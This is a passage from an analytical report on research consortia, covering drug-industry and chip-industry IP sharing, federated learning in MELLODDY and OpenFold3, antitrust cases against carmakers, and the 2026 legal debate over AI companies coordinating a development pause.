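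The participants also disagreed about whether companies should stop sharing just before clinical proof of concept and then each run their own trials, or share the proof-of-concept trial as well. Kelly Edwards pointed out that everyone was struggling to recruit patients and find funding, and asked why companies shouldn't share the trial too. Stephen Eck objected that no one would pay for phase III trials of a drug without a patent.

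Eck's objection applies only to trials that succeed. Most would fail, and sharing a failure saves other companies from repeating it and leaves no one with an unpatented drug. Members could agree to publish failures and let one company keep the rights to a success, but they would have to choose that company before the trial, when each would want to be chosen. They could also publish what the trial showed about the target while the compound's owner kept its patent. The owner would lose some of its lead, because competitors would know the target was worth pursuing, but it would still have a reason to pay for phase III. Arch2POCM, which planned to do without patents altogether, never got far enough to test the objection.

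Consortia have mostly made progress by settling narrower questions than where the whole industry's line should be.

### Who chooses the topics

In the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a European partnership, companies choose the topics before academics join. According to Gastfriend and Lee, the European Commission and the drug industry's European federation each contributed €1 billion, and the companies made their contribution in kind, through staff, samples and laboratory tests.

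The companies also settle intellectual property terms before the initiative publishes its call for proposals, so they have already agreed on the most contentious points by the time academics respond.

With each call, this procedure lets companies change what they share. They can propose work they no longer worry about sharing, and they can leave out topics they consider too sensitive without having to explain why. More than 25 companies have taken part in different combinations, so a project doesn't need the whole industry's approval.

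The academics have less influence. Aled Edwards of the Structural Genomics Consortium wanted the initiative to reconsider a rule that stopped applicants from planning a project with the companies they hoped to work with. Sally John, who liked the initiative's approach overall, said that some of its calls had been less successful than others. Martin Yuille replied that the initiative was changing its procedures in response to experience. A more basic problem, which Vertinsky raised about public partnerships in general, is that public money goes to topics the companies were already willing to share.

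### Graded rights at imec

Imec, the Belgian chip research institute, gives companies in the same programme different rights to the results. *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems* (Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, 2013) explains how this works. Two of its five authors held senior positions at imec, so they knew the system well but were not neutral.

Each company signs its own contract with imec and pays an entrance fee and then a yearly fee. The contract specifies which results the company may use. Imec sorts new results into three main categories:

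| Category | Who does the work | Who owns the result | Who else may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Imec's researchers alone | Imec | Partners, under a non-exclusive licence |
| R1 | Imec's researchers together with those of one or more partners | Imec and those partners | Other partners whose contracts cover it, under a non-exclusive licence |
| R2 | Imec's researchers, for a partner that pays the full cost | That partner | Nobody, including imec |

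A variant of R1, written R1*, lets a company that helped produce a result withhold it from certain other partners. Imec used this in a programme on low-k materials, which insulate the parts of a chip from each other. Several competing equipment makers took part, each with its own material. All partners received the general findings on how such materials work, but imec did not tell equipment makers how well their competitors' materials had performed.

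A chip-stacking programme that began in 2008 and had 34 industrial partners by 2013 shows how R2 works. The programme produced a method for connecting the stacked chips, and some partners then paid imec for private research on applying it to their own processes and wafers. SEMATECH's members drew a similar line when they agreed to share single manufacturing steps but not how they combined them.

Imec's shared programmes cover technology three to eight years from the market, while research two or three years away takes place in projects with one partner. Each technology therefore becomes more proprietary as it approaches the market, and imec starts new shared programmes on the next one. The boundary between shared and proprietary research can move for every technology even if the industry as a whole shares as much as before.

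Imec wants to keep its share of R1 results because it builds later programmes on them, and those programmes attract new partners. Shared ownership also makes it harder for one company to obstruct the rest. *IMEC Industrial Affiliation Program (IIAP) as IPR model to set up nanotechnology* (Ryckaert and Van den Broeck, 2008) describes imec's policy as preventing partners from blocking each other with intellectual property.

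Leten and colleagues expected partners to ask for more private work, leading to fewer R1 results and more restricted or private ones. Chipmakers had long followed a common plan for making components smaller, which made it easy to identify research that everyone would need. As they turned to adding new functions to chips, their markets became less predictable and their needs less alike.

### Projects that only some members fund

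Members of a consortium can also choose which projects to pay for. By 1995, SEMATECH had turned from manufacturing processes to equipment. When it set up its project on 300-millimetre wafers that year, only six of its ten members joined. Hewlett-Packard, National Semiconductor, Rockwell and Digital stayed out. Seven foreign companies also joined, so the $26 million cost came to $2 million for each of the thirteen participants. The six American companies would have had to pay more than $4 million each on their own.

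Ham and colleagues report that early plans called for a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the prospective members chose a cheaper option. Because the project only tested machines, its members did not expect it to own any intellectual property, whereas SEMATECH obtained 89 patents between 1989 and 1996. The lack of intellectual property probably made it easier for the companies to agree.

Samsung and LG Semicon left the project at the end of 1997, and Samsung took part in the competing Japanese one. The other companies continued, and when their project became part of International SEMATECH in 1998, all ten American members took part. An optional project can therefore let the more willing companies test whether sharing works before the rest commit.

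If every member had to approve every project, the company with the most to lose from sharing would decide how much the consortium did. Optional projects avoid this, but companies that don't pay for them may still benefit. For instance, chipmakers in the American and Japanese projects agreed to accept only two systems for carrying wafers around a factory, after the industry had used ten for the previous wafer size. Any chipmaker could benefit from the simpler equipment, even if it hadn't helped pay for the testing.

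### Terms for latecomers

At the 2010 workshop, Power asked what a company should receive if it joins a consortium late, and what should happen if a member contributes less than the others. Gastfriend and Lee list this among the biggest difficulties in drug collaborations.

Charging every company the same fee, whenever it joins, would give companies a reason to wait. Suppose it costs 20 to join a project that has an even chance of success. A company that joins at the start pays 20 whatever happens, while one that waits and joins only if the project succeeds pays nothing half the time. The late fee would have to be 40 for both to pay the same on average. If the consortium charges latecomers only 20, every company would rather wait, and the project may never begin.

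The foreign companies that joined International SEMATECH in 1998 got full access to new work but not to earlier work. They needed permission to use earlier unpublished data, had no guaranteed right to license SEMATECH's patents, and needed written approval to use the inventions. The reasons for these restrictions were political, but the same terms could protect founding members that had taken the early risks.

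Imec charges an entrance fee, partly to pay for the knowledge it already has when a programme starts. Other consortia give existing members more say over newcomers. Under the rules of ISPT (2024), a Dutch organisation for joint research on industrial processes, a project's board advises on a newcomer's rights and obligations, and all existing contractors must agree in writing before the newcomer can join. This protects companies that have already invested, but it could also allow one member to keep out a competitor.

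### Keeping people apart

Even a detailed contract can't fully control what engineers learn from each other when they work together, and consortia want some of this learning. In the American project on 300-millimetre wafers, employees on assignment from member companies filled about 90% of the technical positions, so they could take what they learned back to their employers. A company could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping these employees away from competing products when they return, but it would get less out of the consortium.

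Selete, the consortium that ten Japanese chipmakers formed in 1996, had to protect the secrets of equipment suppliers. It brought their machines into one laboratory, where engineers on assignment from the chipmakers tested them. According to Ham and colleagues, Selete put up temporary barriers between similar machines and sent each supplier a weekly report on how its machine was performing. It later moved some of the testing to the suppliers' own sites, as SEMATECH had done.

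Imec relies more on its own staff. In the chip-stacking programme, imec employed 69% of the researchers, partners lent 24%, and the rest were doctoral students. Partners' contracts also determine which meetings imec lets them attend. The people who know most about everyone's work are therefore mostly employees of an institute that doesn't sell chips, although they could leave for a company that does.

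### Sharing a model without sharing the data

Drug companies have since found a way to learn from each other's data without disclosing it. In federated learning, several organisations train one AI model together while each keeps its data on its own computers. Ten companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, tried this between 2019 and 2022 in MELLODDY, a project of the Innovative Medicines Initiative.

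The companies wanted to predict from a molecule's structure how it would behave in laboratory tests, for example whether it would act on a certain protein or be toxic. They had decades of results to learn from, but patents did not yet protect most of them, so no company was willing to show them to a competitor. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project got around this problem.

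The model has two parts. A shared "trunk" turns each molecule into a set of numbers that are useful for many predictions, and a private "head" uses those numbers to predict the results of one company's own tests. In symbols,

h = σ(W₀x) and ŷ = Wₙh

where x describes the molecule, W₀ contains the numbers in the trunk that training adjusts, σ is a simple function, and Wₙ belongs to company n alone. The result, ŷ, is the company's set of predictions. Training goes as follows:

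1. Each company uses the same software to turn its molecules into "fingerprints", which record the structural features that each molecule has. It removes the original structures and the names of its tests and targets.
2. The company runs a small batch of its data through the model and calculates how the trunk and its own head should change to make the predictions more accurate.
3. It encrypts the changes to the trunk and sends them to a central server. The changes to the head stay private.
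4. The server adds up the changes from all ten companies and sends back the total.
5. Every company updates its copy of the trunk with the total, updates its own head, and starts again with the next batch.

The encryption matters because someone who saw one company's changes to the trunk could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether it had used a particular compound, and so what it might be working on. MELLODDY hid each company's changes by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total.

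Suppose three companies, A, B and C, hold the numbers 2, 5 and −1 and want to add them up. A and B secretly agree on the number 10, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 4, and B and C with 7. A then sends a server 2 + 10 + 4 = 16, B sends 5 − 10 + 7 = 2, and C sends −1 − 4 − 7 = −12. The secret numbers cancel, so the total is 6, but the server can't work out any company's original number. In MELLODDY the companies also added another secret number that only they could remove, so the server did not learn the true total either.

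A company could still learn from the total that somebody had used a certain compound, but not who. This protection would fail if one company left, because the others could test for the compound before and after that company's departure. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups, so the terms of entry affected security as well as fairness. An outside firm audited the system, all the partners approved it, and at least three companies had to review every later change to the code.

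All ten companies got better models than they could train alone, but the gains were modest. The shared models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% better at estimating how active they were. They could also make confident predictions for a 10% wider range of molecules. Oldenhof and colleagues measure improvement as a share of the distance between a company's own model and a perfect one, so a 4% gain would raise a score of 0.60 to about 0.62. Computing for the final year cost about $1.2 million.

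The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports combined data of more than 2.6 billion results on over 21 million molecules. More data kept improving the predictions, but with diminishing returns. The gains were markedly larger for safety tests and for tests of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. Companies were also quicker to share biomarkers of harm than of benefit, so sharing may sometimes help most in the work companies are most willing to share.

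It is unclear whether each company gets a fair return from the arrangement. By default, every data point counted equally, so companies with more data had more influence on the trunk, but all of them received the same trunk. A company with an unusually large collection probably gave more than it got. This is hard to check because the encryption hides how much each contribution helped, which would become a serious problem if the members wanted to sell the model and divide the money. MELLODDY's terms were simpler. Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) reported at the project's launch that members could use whatever predictions emerged during the three years.

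A more recent project has achieved much larger gains. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started it to improve OpenFold3, an AI model from Columbia University that predicts the shape a protein and a drug molecule form when they bind. Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the system, reported in *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) that Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own data for a few steps, and a central server then combines the copies.

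The five companies used more than 20,000 private structures, which Apheris' *Federated Network* says roughly tripled the relevant data available for training. They tested the model on 1,056 other private structures. It placed the drug molecule correctly in 46.8% of them, compared with 28.9% for the original model and 36.5% for Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the comparison. These figures come from 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. The shared model also did better than any model a single company trained on its own data. Another version, trained with newer public data but no private structures, performed clearly worse, so the companies' data made the difference.

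The report attributes the larger gains to a better underlying model, more mature engineering and improved methods of federated learning. The scarcity of data probably helped too. The public database contains only about 10,000 structures that pair a protein with a drug-like molecule, so each company's collection added a lot. MELLODDY's members already had large collections of test results, so they had less to gain from a competitor's data.

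Standardizing the data was the hardest part of the training, because the companies used different file formats, names and annotations. When one company ran into a format problem, the others could use the solution. Attempts to extract private structures from the finished model yielded nothing usable.

AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are now working with AstraZeneca on a further project, AISB Bind. Apheris does not name Astex or Takeda as participants. The new model is meant to predict how small molecules bind to proteins, a task closer to the decision about which compound to develop. The companies are therefore sharing what they learn at a stage nearer to the finished drug, but they still keep their compounds and test results to themselves.

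## When the label hides an agreement not to compete

Drug companies that train an AI model together can each use it to compete as hard as before. Some agreements between rivals partly restrict their freedom to compete, and their members may call these precompetitive too.

Members of a consortium can make three different kinds of agreement. They can agree to share results, as the SNP Consortium did with its gene map. They can agree on what to research, which usually means pursuing some ideas and dropping others. Or they can agree not to do something, such as sell an improved product before a certain date.

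Companies that share a research result are each still free to do as much with it as they can. The effect of planning research together is less clear. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that set their research budgets jointly do more research if most of the benefit leaks to rivals, but less if little of it does. An agreement to hold back on research produces no knowledge and gives its members only an assurance that no rival will pull ahead.

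A promise among competitors not to add a feature can be worth a great deal to them. Suppose four companies sell the same kind of product, and a safety feature would cost each of them 10 a year. A company that adds the feature takes 15 a year in profit from the other three. Adding it is profitable whatever the others do, so all four add it. Their gains from each other then cancel out, and each company is 10 a year worse off than if none had added it. A promise not to add the feature would save each company that 10 but leave their customers without it.

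### What US law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies and other agreements "in restraint of trade". The prohibition covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to delay a product does not break it.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning they do not consider the companies' reasons. These include price-fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make, improve or release less than they otherwise would. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Contreras and Vertinsky explain that courts then ask what the companies intended, how free each remains to compete, what information they exchange, how long the agreement lasts and how much of the market they control. Good intentions don't necessarily save an agreement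 that harms competition.

Joint research normally comes under the rule of reason, because it can spread costs and combine skills that no single company has. It can also reduce the number of independent attempts at a problem, and one of the abandoned attempts might have worked best.

Since research may be years away from a product, the authorities consider research and development markets, the competition to develop a particular new product or a close substitute, as well as what companies already sell. In 1996 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, examined a merger between the drug companies Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz. Both held important gene therapy patents, though no company yet had approval to sell a gene therapy. The FTC worried that the merged company, Novartis, would refuse to license the patents and leave others unable to develop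 gene therapies. Novartis agreed to license the patents to Rhone-Poulenc, one of its main competitors.

Gene therapy was precompetitive in the sense that there were no products, but the FTC still found competition worth protecting. The agencies have mostly used this reasoning against mergers, though, and even antitrust officials disagree about how broadly it should apply.

Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, and extended the act to joint production in 1993. Under the act, courts must judge whether a joint venture is reasonable and cannot treat it as automatically illegal. Companies also face smaller damages if they notify the authorities of who is taking part and what they plan to do. Someone who wins a private antitrust case can normally recover three times the loss, so a $10 million loss could cost the companies $30 million.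 After notification, they would owe only the $10 million and legal fees. The drug companies' Serious Adverse Events Consortium filed these notifications and involved its lawyers in every board meeting.

The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. Contreras and Vertinsky describe a less rigid rule, under which limits on production or on members' other research may be acceptable if "reasonably required to carry out the purpose" of the venture. On their reading, members might be able to agree not to sell a prototype until they had finished testing it. An agreement simply to slow down would have trouble qualifying, because it would not support a joint project.

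### Why the stage of research is a poor test

US antitrust law has no category of precompetitive research, and Contreras and Vertinsky argue that companies are wrong to rely on the label for protection. They say research can harm competition even at an early stage and help it even at a late one.

In one hypothetical case, three biotechnology firms account for 75% of the industry's spending on a new treatment for a rare lung cancer. No drugs are approved for the cancer, and none of the three firms has a trial under way. They agree to share data from their failed trials and to run joint studies to identify the most promising approach. They keep the results to themselves and leave out two smaller competitors.

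Many people in the drug industry would probably call this collaboration precompetitive, since the work is at an early stage and the data come from failures. But Contreras and Vertinsky expect it to raise serious antitrust concerns. The firms want to reduce the number of approaches they pursue, and they could leave excluded competitors too far behind to continue. Nothing separates the joint work from each firm's decisions about its own products. The main benefit is saving the firms money, which is not enough to justify an agreement that otherwise harms competition.

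Patients might lose out if firms agree to pursue only one approach. Suppose three firms each have a different approach, and each approach has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Pursuing only one would save two-thirds of the cost but reduce the chance of a treatment to 20%. Sharing data would have to raise that approach's chance to about 49% to make up the difference. If the firms shared their data and still pursued all three approaches, patients would benefit from the data without losing the other two attempts.

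Publishing the results would only partly solve the problem. In another of the hypothetical cases, six companies that account for more than 90% of private US spending on Parkinson's disease look for biomarkers together and publish what they find. Contreras and Vertinsky still see a significant risk to competition, because the companies would probably cut back their own research. They think the benefits might outweigh this risk.

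They contrast these cases with a joint venture between two companies that already sell flu drugs and together hold 55% of the market. A third company has the only flu drug approved for children and refuses to license its patents. The joint venture develops, makes and sells a competing drug for children, and the two companies share its results with nobody else. None of this is precompetitive in the usual sense, but parents would have two drugs to choose from instead of one. A company lawyer who relied on the label could easily approve the cancer project and reject this one.

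### Smog controls

American carmakers shared research on pollution controls for more than a decade, and the government eventually accused them of using the arrangement to hold the technology back. They began after scientists identified cars as a major source of smog in the early 1950s. In a 1973 ruling on a later lawsuit, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, federal judge Manuel Real describes the agreement the carmakers signed in July 1955. They agreed to license their patents to each other and exchange technical data on pollution-control devices. Through an engineering committee, they also agreed not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented.

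In 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since 1953. It said they had conspired to avoid competing in researching, making and installing the devices, and in buying patents from outsiders. Time reported that year that the federal government had encouraged the companies to work together on these devices.

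One example from the states and cities that brought their own lawsuits was positive crankcase ventilation, which sends gases that leak past the pistons back into the engine to burn. The plaintiffs said the carmakers could have installed it from the 1960 model year but waited until 1961 in California and 1963 in the rest of the country.

The carmakers' likely motive differs a little from the one in the earlier example. A buyer gains almost nothing from a cleaner exhaust, because other people breathe most of the fumes, so the first company to install the device would not have won many customers. But it would have shown regulators that the device worked, and they could then have required every company to install it. An agreement to install the device at the same time would have removed this risk.

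The government's case never reached trial. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), a grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, and the two sides then took eight months to negotiate a settlement. Several states and cities asked the court to reject the settlement or include an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim damages. The carmakers refused to settle on those terms, and the court approved the agreement in October 1969 without an admission.

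The 1969 settlement restricted both delay by the carmakers and their sharing of research. *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (Curtis, 1981) describes it as prohibiting the companies from exchanging confidential information on emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. In 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers tried to relax these terms. Judge Jesse Curtis blocked the change because the department had skipped legally required steps, including asking for public comments.

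The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed joint research on pollution controls but continued to forbid agreements to delay installing them. The companies could submit a joint statement to a regulator, but they could not agree to withhold individual statements. If they agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the agreement to the Justice Department.

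The 1982 terms seem better targeted than the original ones. If carmakers can learn from each other but each remains free to install what works, knowledge spreads and any of them can still put pressure on the rest. Banning the exchange of research also protects competition, but it makes every company solve the same problems on its own. One argument for the broader ban is that engineers who meet regularly to discuss devices can easily come to an understanding about when to use them, and an investigator would struggle to prove it.

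The states wanted the carmakers to install pollution controls on cars they had already sold, but never got that remedy. Real ruled in 1973 that antitrust law exists to protect competition and could not be used to remedy smog. An appeals court agreed three years later, noting that the states themselves described the harm as "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The carmakers' agreement could therefore be illegal for restricting competition, but the states had no antitrust claim for the damage it did to people's lungs.

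### Tanks for diesel cars

The European Commission drew a similar line in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. The case concerned how diesel cars clean nitrogen oxides from their exhaust. The cars inject a urea solution called AdBlue, which turns the oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but the car then needs a larger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills, which drivers dislike.

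Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each company could then be confident that the others would not offer much cleaner cars. The Commission concluded that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so. The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests.

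Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the arrangement. Volkswagen had to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. All the companies acknowledged their part and settled.

This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price-fixing or sharing out of customers, and it reduced the fines for that reason. European law gave it a firmer footing than US law would have, because the EU treaty specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable:

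| Case | What the carmakers could do together | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| US carmakers, 1982 judgment | Research pollution controls; submit joint statements to regulators | Agree to delay installing controls; agree not to submit individual statements |
| German carmakers, 2021 decision | Standardise the AdBlue filler neck; discuss quality standards for AdBlue; develop dosing software | Agree on tank sizes and refill distances; exchange sensitive information about them |

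The software was at least as close to a finished product as the tank sizes were, so the stage of the work doesn't explain the difference. Each company could still build a cleaner car than the others while sharing a program or filler neck, but the understanding about tanks limited how clean any of the cars was likely to be.

When companies agree on a minimum standard, for safety or anything else, each can still exceed it and advertise the fact. They have agreed not to compete on it only if they also agree that nobody will exceed it. But a minimum can become a limit without any written promise, especially when the same engineers meet every few months and can see what the others are planning.

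### Can AI companies agree to slow down?

AI companies have raised a harder version of this problem. The carmakers allegedly delayed equipment that would have reduced harm, while some AI companies want to delay the product itself because they think developing it too quickly is dangerous. Both involve competitors agreeing to release something later than they would have alone, though the effects on safety might be opposite.

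OpenAI's charter has long promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that a decision to stop competing would be OpenAI's alone, so it would not break the ban on agreements. But the other developer would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two might then have an agreement to restrict output.

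The most detailed proposal for a coordinated pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, which would stop work on similar models. All of them would resume after someone had investigated the danger and reduced it to an agreed level. Felstead assesses several ways of arranging this in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026):

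| Arrangement | What each company commits to | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Nothing; it decides for itself under public pressure | Low |
| A common auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate, since one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| A formal agreement | A promise to the other companies to pause | High, since a court might treat it as an output restriction and condemn it per se |

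A pause is most likely to hold if companies commit to it, check on each other and punish anyone who breaks it. These same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A company that pauses on its own avoids this legal risk, but may just let a less careful competitor take the lead.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it made people safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because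 the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But a company's lawyers cannot count on that, and may not want to spend years in court finding out.

### The missing guidelines

Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they have since withdrawn. The guidelines said the agencies would not normally challenge a research project if at least three independent competitors outside it could do comparable work. This would not have helped a consortium of all the leading AI developers, but the guidelines also described most joint research as good for competition.

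The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the document relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, complained in comments to the agencies that they had withdrawn the guidelines without offering a replacement "or even intimating plans" for one.

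In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and according to ProMarket they singled out emerging technologies and data sharing. Several groups used the inquiry to ask for clearer rules on AI. The Mercatus Center argued that joint AI research before commercialisation can benefit everyone, provided it does not unnecessarily restrain competition downstream. If the companies met that condition, there would be little reason to worry about how early the research was.

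The International Center for Law & Economics argued that unclear law does harm mostly by preventing collaborations. This is plausible but hard to check, because a company that does not want to help a competitor can always say that its lawyers objected.

The best evidence that antitrust law is hindering cooperation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies say that Chinese developers do this to their models on an industrial scale, and each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Rivalry is a less convincing explanation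 for this caution than usual, because all the members would benefit from stopping distillation.

### A bill to protect collaboration

Schnabel and Crane describe this testimony in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, August 2026) and argue that Congress should act. They support the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced on 23 July with two members of the House. Schnabel and Crane had worked on a similar proposal, and their organisation advised the sponsors on the bill.

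The bill lists six kinds of risk. They include theft or distillation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with making weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off. It also covers AI that improves itself in ways that create these dangers, and weak security that exposes systems to them. Companies could share information about these risks and help each other deal with them. They could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model.

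A company that relied on the protection would have to prove it acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. It would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that broke antitrust law, and a court could also stop one that was likely to make the risks worse.

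Schnabel and Crane cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that competitors could share information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous because an agency's statement does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. In 2015 Congress passed a law that protected this sharing.

The precedent supports the bill's protection for sharing information better than its protection for delays, because the 2015 law let companies tell each other about attacks but did not let them agree to sell less software.

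Schnabel and Crane think the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but the good-faith test may be hard to apply. Developers spend enormous sums trying to keep up with each other, and a joint pause would let them all save money while keeping their relative positions. A company could sincerely want a pause for safety reasons and also profit from it. A judge would then have to decide whether safety was the company's only purpose, with little evidence apart from what its executives had written.

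### The September essay and the lawsuit

The dispute became concrete on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on AI companies to cooperate in slowing development and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement the same day, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had recognised the antitrust problem, writing that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them.

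Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in the case, Buist v. Anthropic, seek to represent subscribers across the country. They say that the companies have agreed to improve their products more slowly and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money. They trace the agreement to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

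The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The 1982 carmakers' judgment drew the same distinction when it allowed joint statements to regulators but prohibited joint delay.

Much will probably depend on whether the executives' statements amount to an agreement. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman's remark describes a decision by one company if he meant that OpenAI would slow down whatever its competitors did, but it is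 much more useful to the plaintiffs if he meant that OpenAI would slow down because the others had promised to. An agreement can be illegal without being secret or written as a contract, but four people can also support the same idea without promising each other anything.

The subscribers have one advantage over the states that sued the carmakers, because they complain of getting a worse product for the same price, which is the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent. The states complained about dirty air, and the courts considered that the wrong kind of harm. If a slowdown made the world safer, most of the benefit would go to people outside the case, and under the engineers' decision the court might not be able to count it. The subscribers would still have to show that an agreement existed and that it reduced what they received.

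The lawsuit also supports Schnabel and Crane's point about official guidance. Even if the antitrust agencies had approved of a slowdown, these plaintiffs could have sued.

### Doubts about an exemption

Federal officials have been skeptical of the companies' request for legal protection. In September, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, as companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, the Trump administration called the effort "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the companies from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

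Critics of large technology companies are suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They do not reject safety talks between the companies, but they want them organised differently until Washington provides better leadership.

The carmakers' history gives these critics a reasonable case. The carmakers, too, could say they were working together on a public problem at the government's request. A person can believe AI executives are honest about the danger and still worry about letting the largest companies decide when everyone, including smaller competitors, should slow down.

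The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to provide guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for agreeing on standards that harm competition, and suggested that the agencies could promptly answer companies' questions about particular plans. Another preferred direct regulation of AI. At least one was willing to consider an exemption.

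Existing law is probably adequate for most sharing of safety research. Courts would judge such sharing under the rule of reason, and it leaves each company free to do better than the rest. Guidance would help nervous lawyers approve it. Joint decisions about what to research need more care, particularly if nearly every capable company takes part and stops working on its own approach. But guidance alone could not make a formal agreement to pause legally safe for the companies.

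Felstead suggests that Congress could require developers to pause when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Companies that obeyed the same law would not be conspiring, and they would not have to trust each other's motives. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Congress, instead of the companies, would also decide what is too dangerous, although the companies know far more about their own models.

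An American exemption would also not apply in Europe, where the companies sell their models too. The European Commission has already fined competitors for agreeing not to improve their products as much as they could.

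## When members give the consortium the work they do not want

A consortium with no hidden agreement can still achieve little if its members keep their best projects and people for themselves and contribute what is left. They may mean no harm and simply contribute what they would miss least. Firms share research when they expect little advantage from keeping it private, so a consortium should expect to receive work with low exclusive value. Whether this is a problem depends on how useful that work is to everyone else.

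### Choosing the cheapest project

Suppose each member has ten research projects and must contribute one. The exclusive value of each project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the average is 50. A member that wants to lose as little as possible gives the project with the lowest exclusive value, and that value averages about 9. Ten random points divide the range into eleven gaps of equal average length, so the lowest point is on average 100/11.

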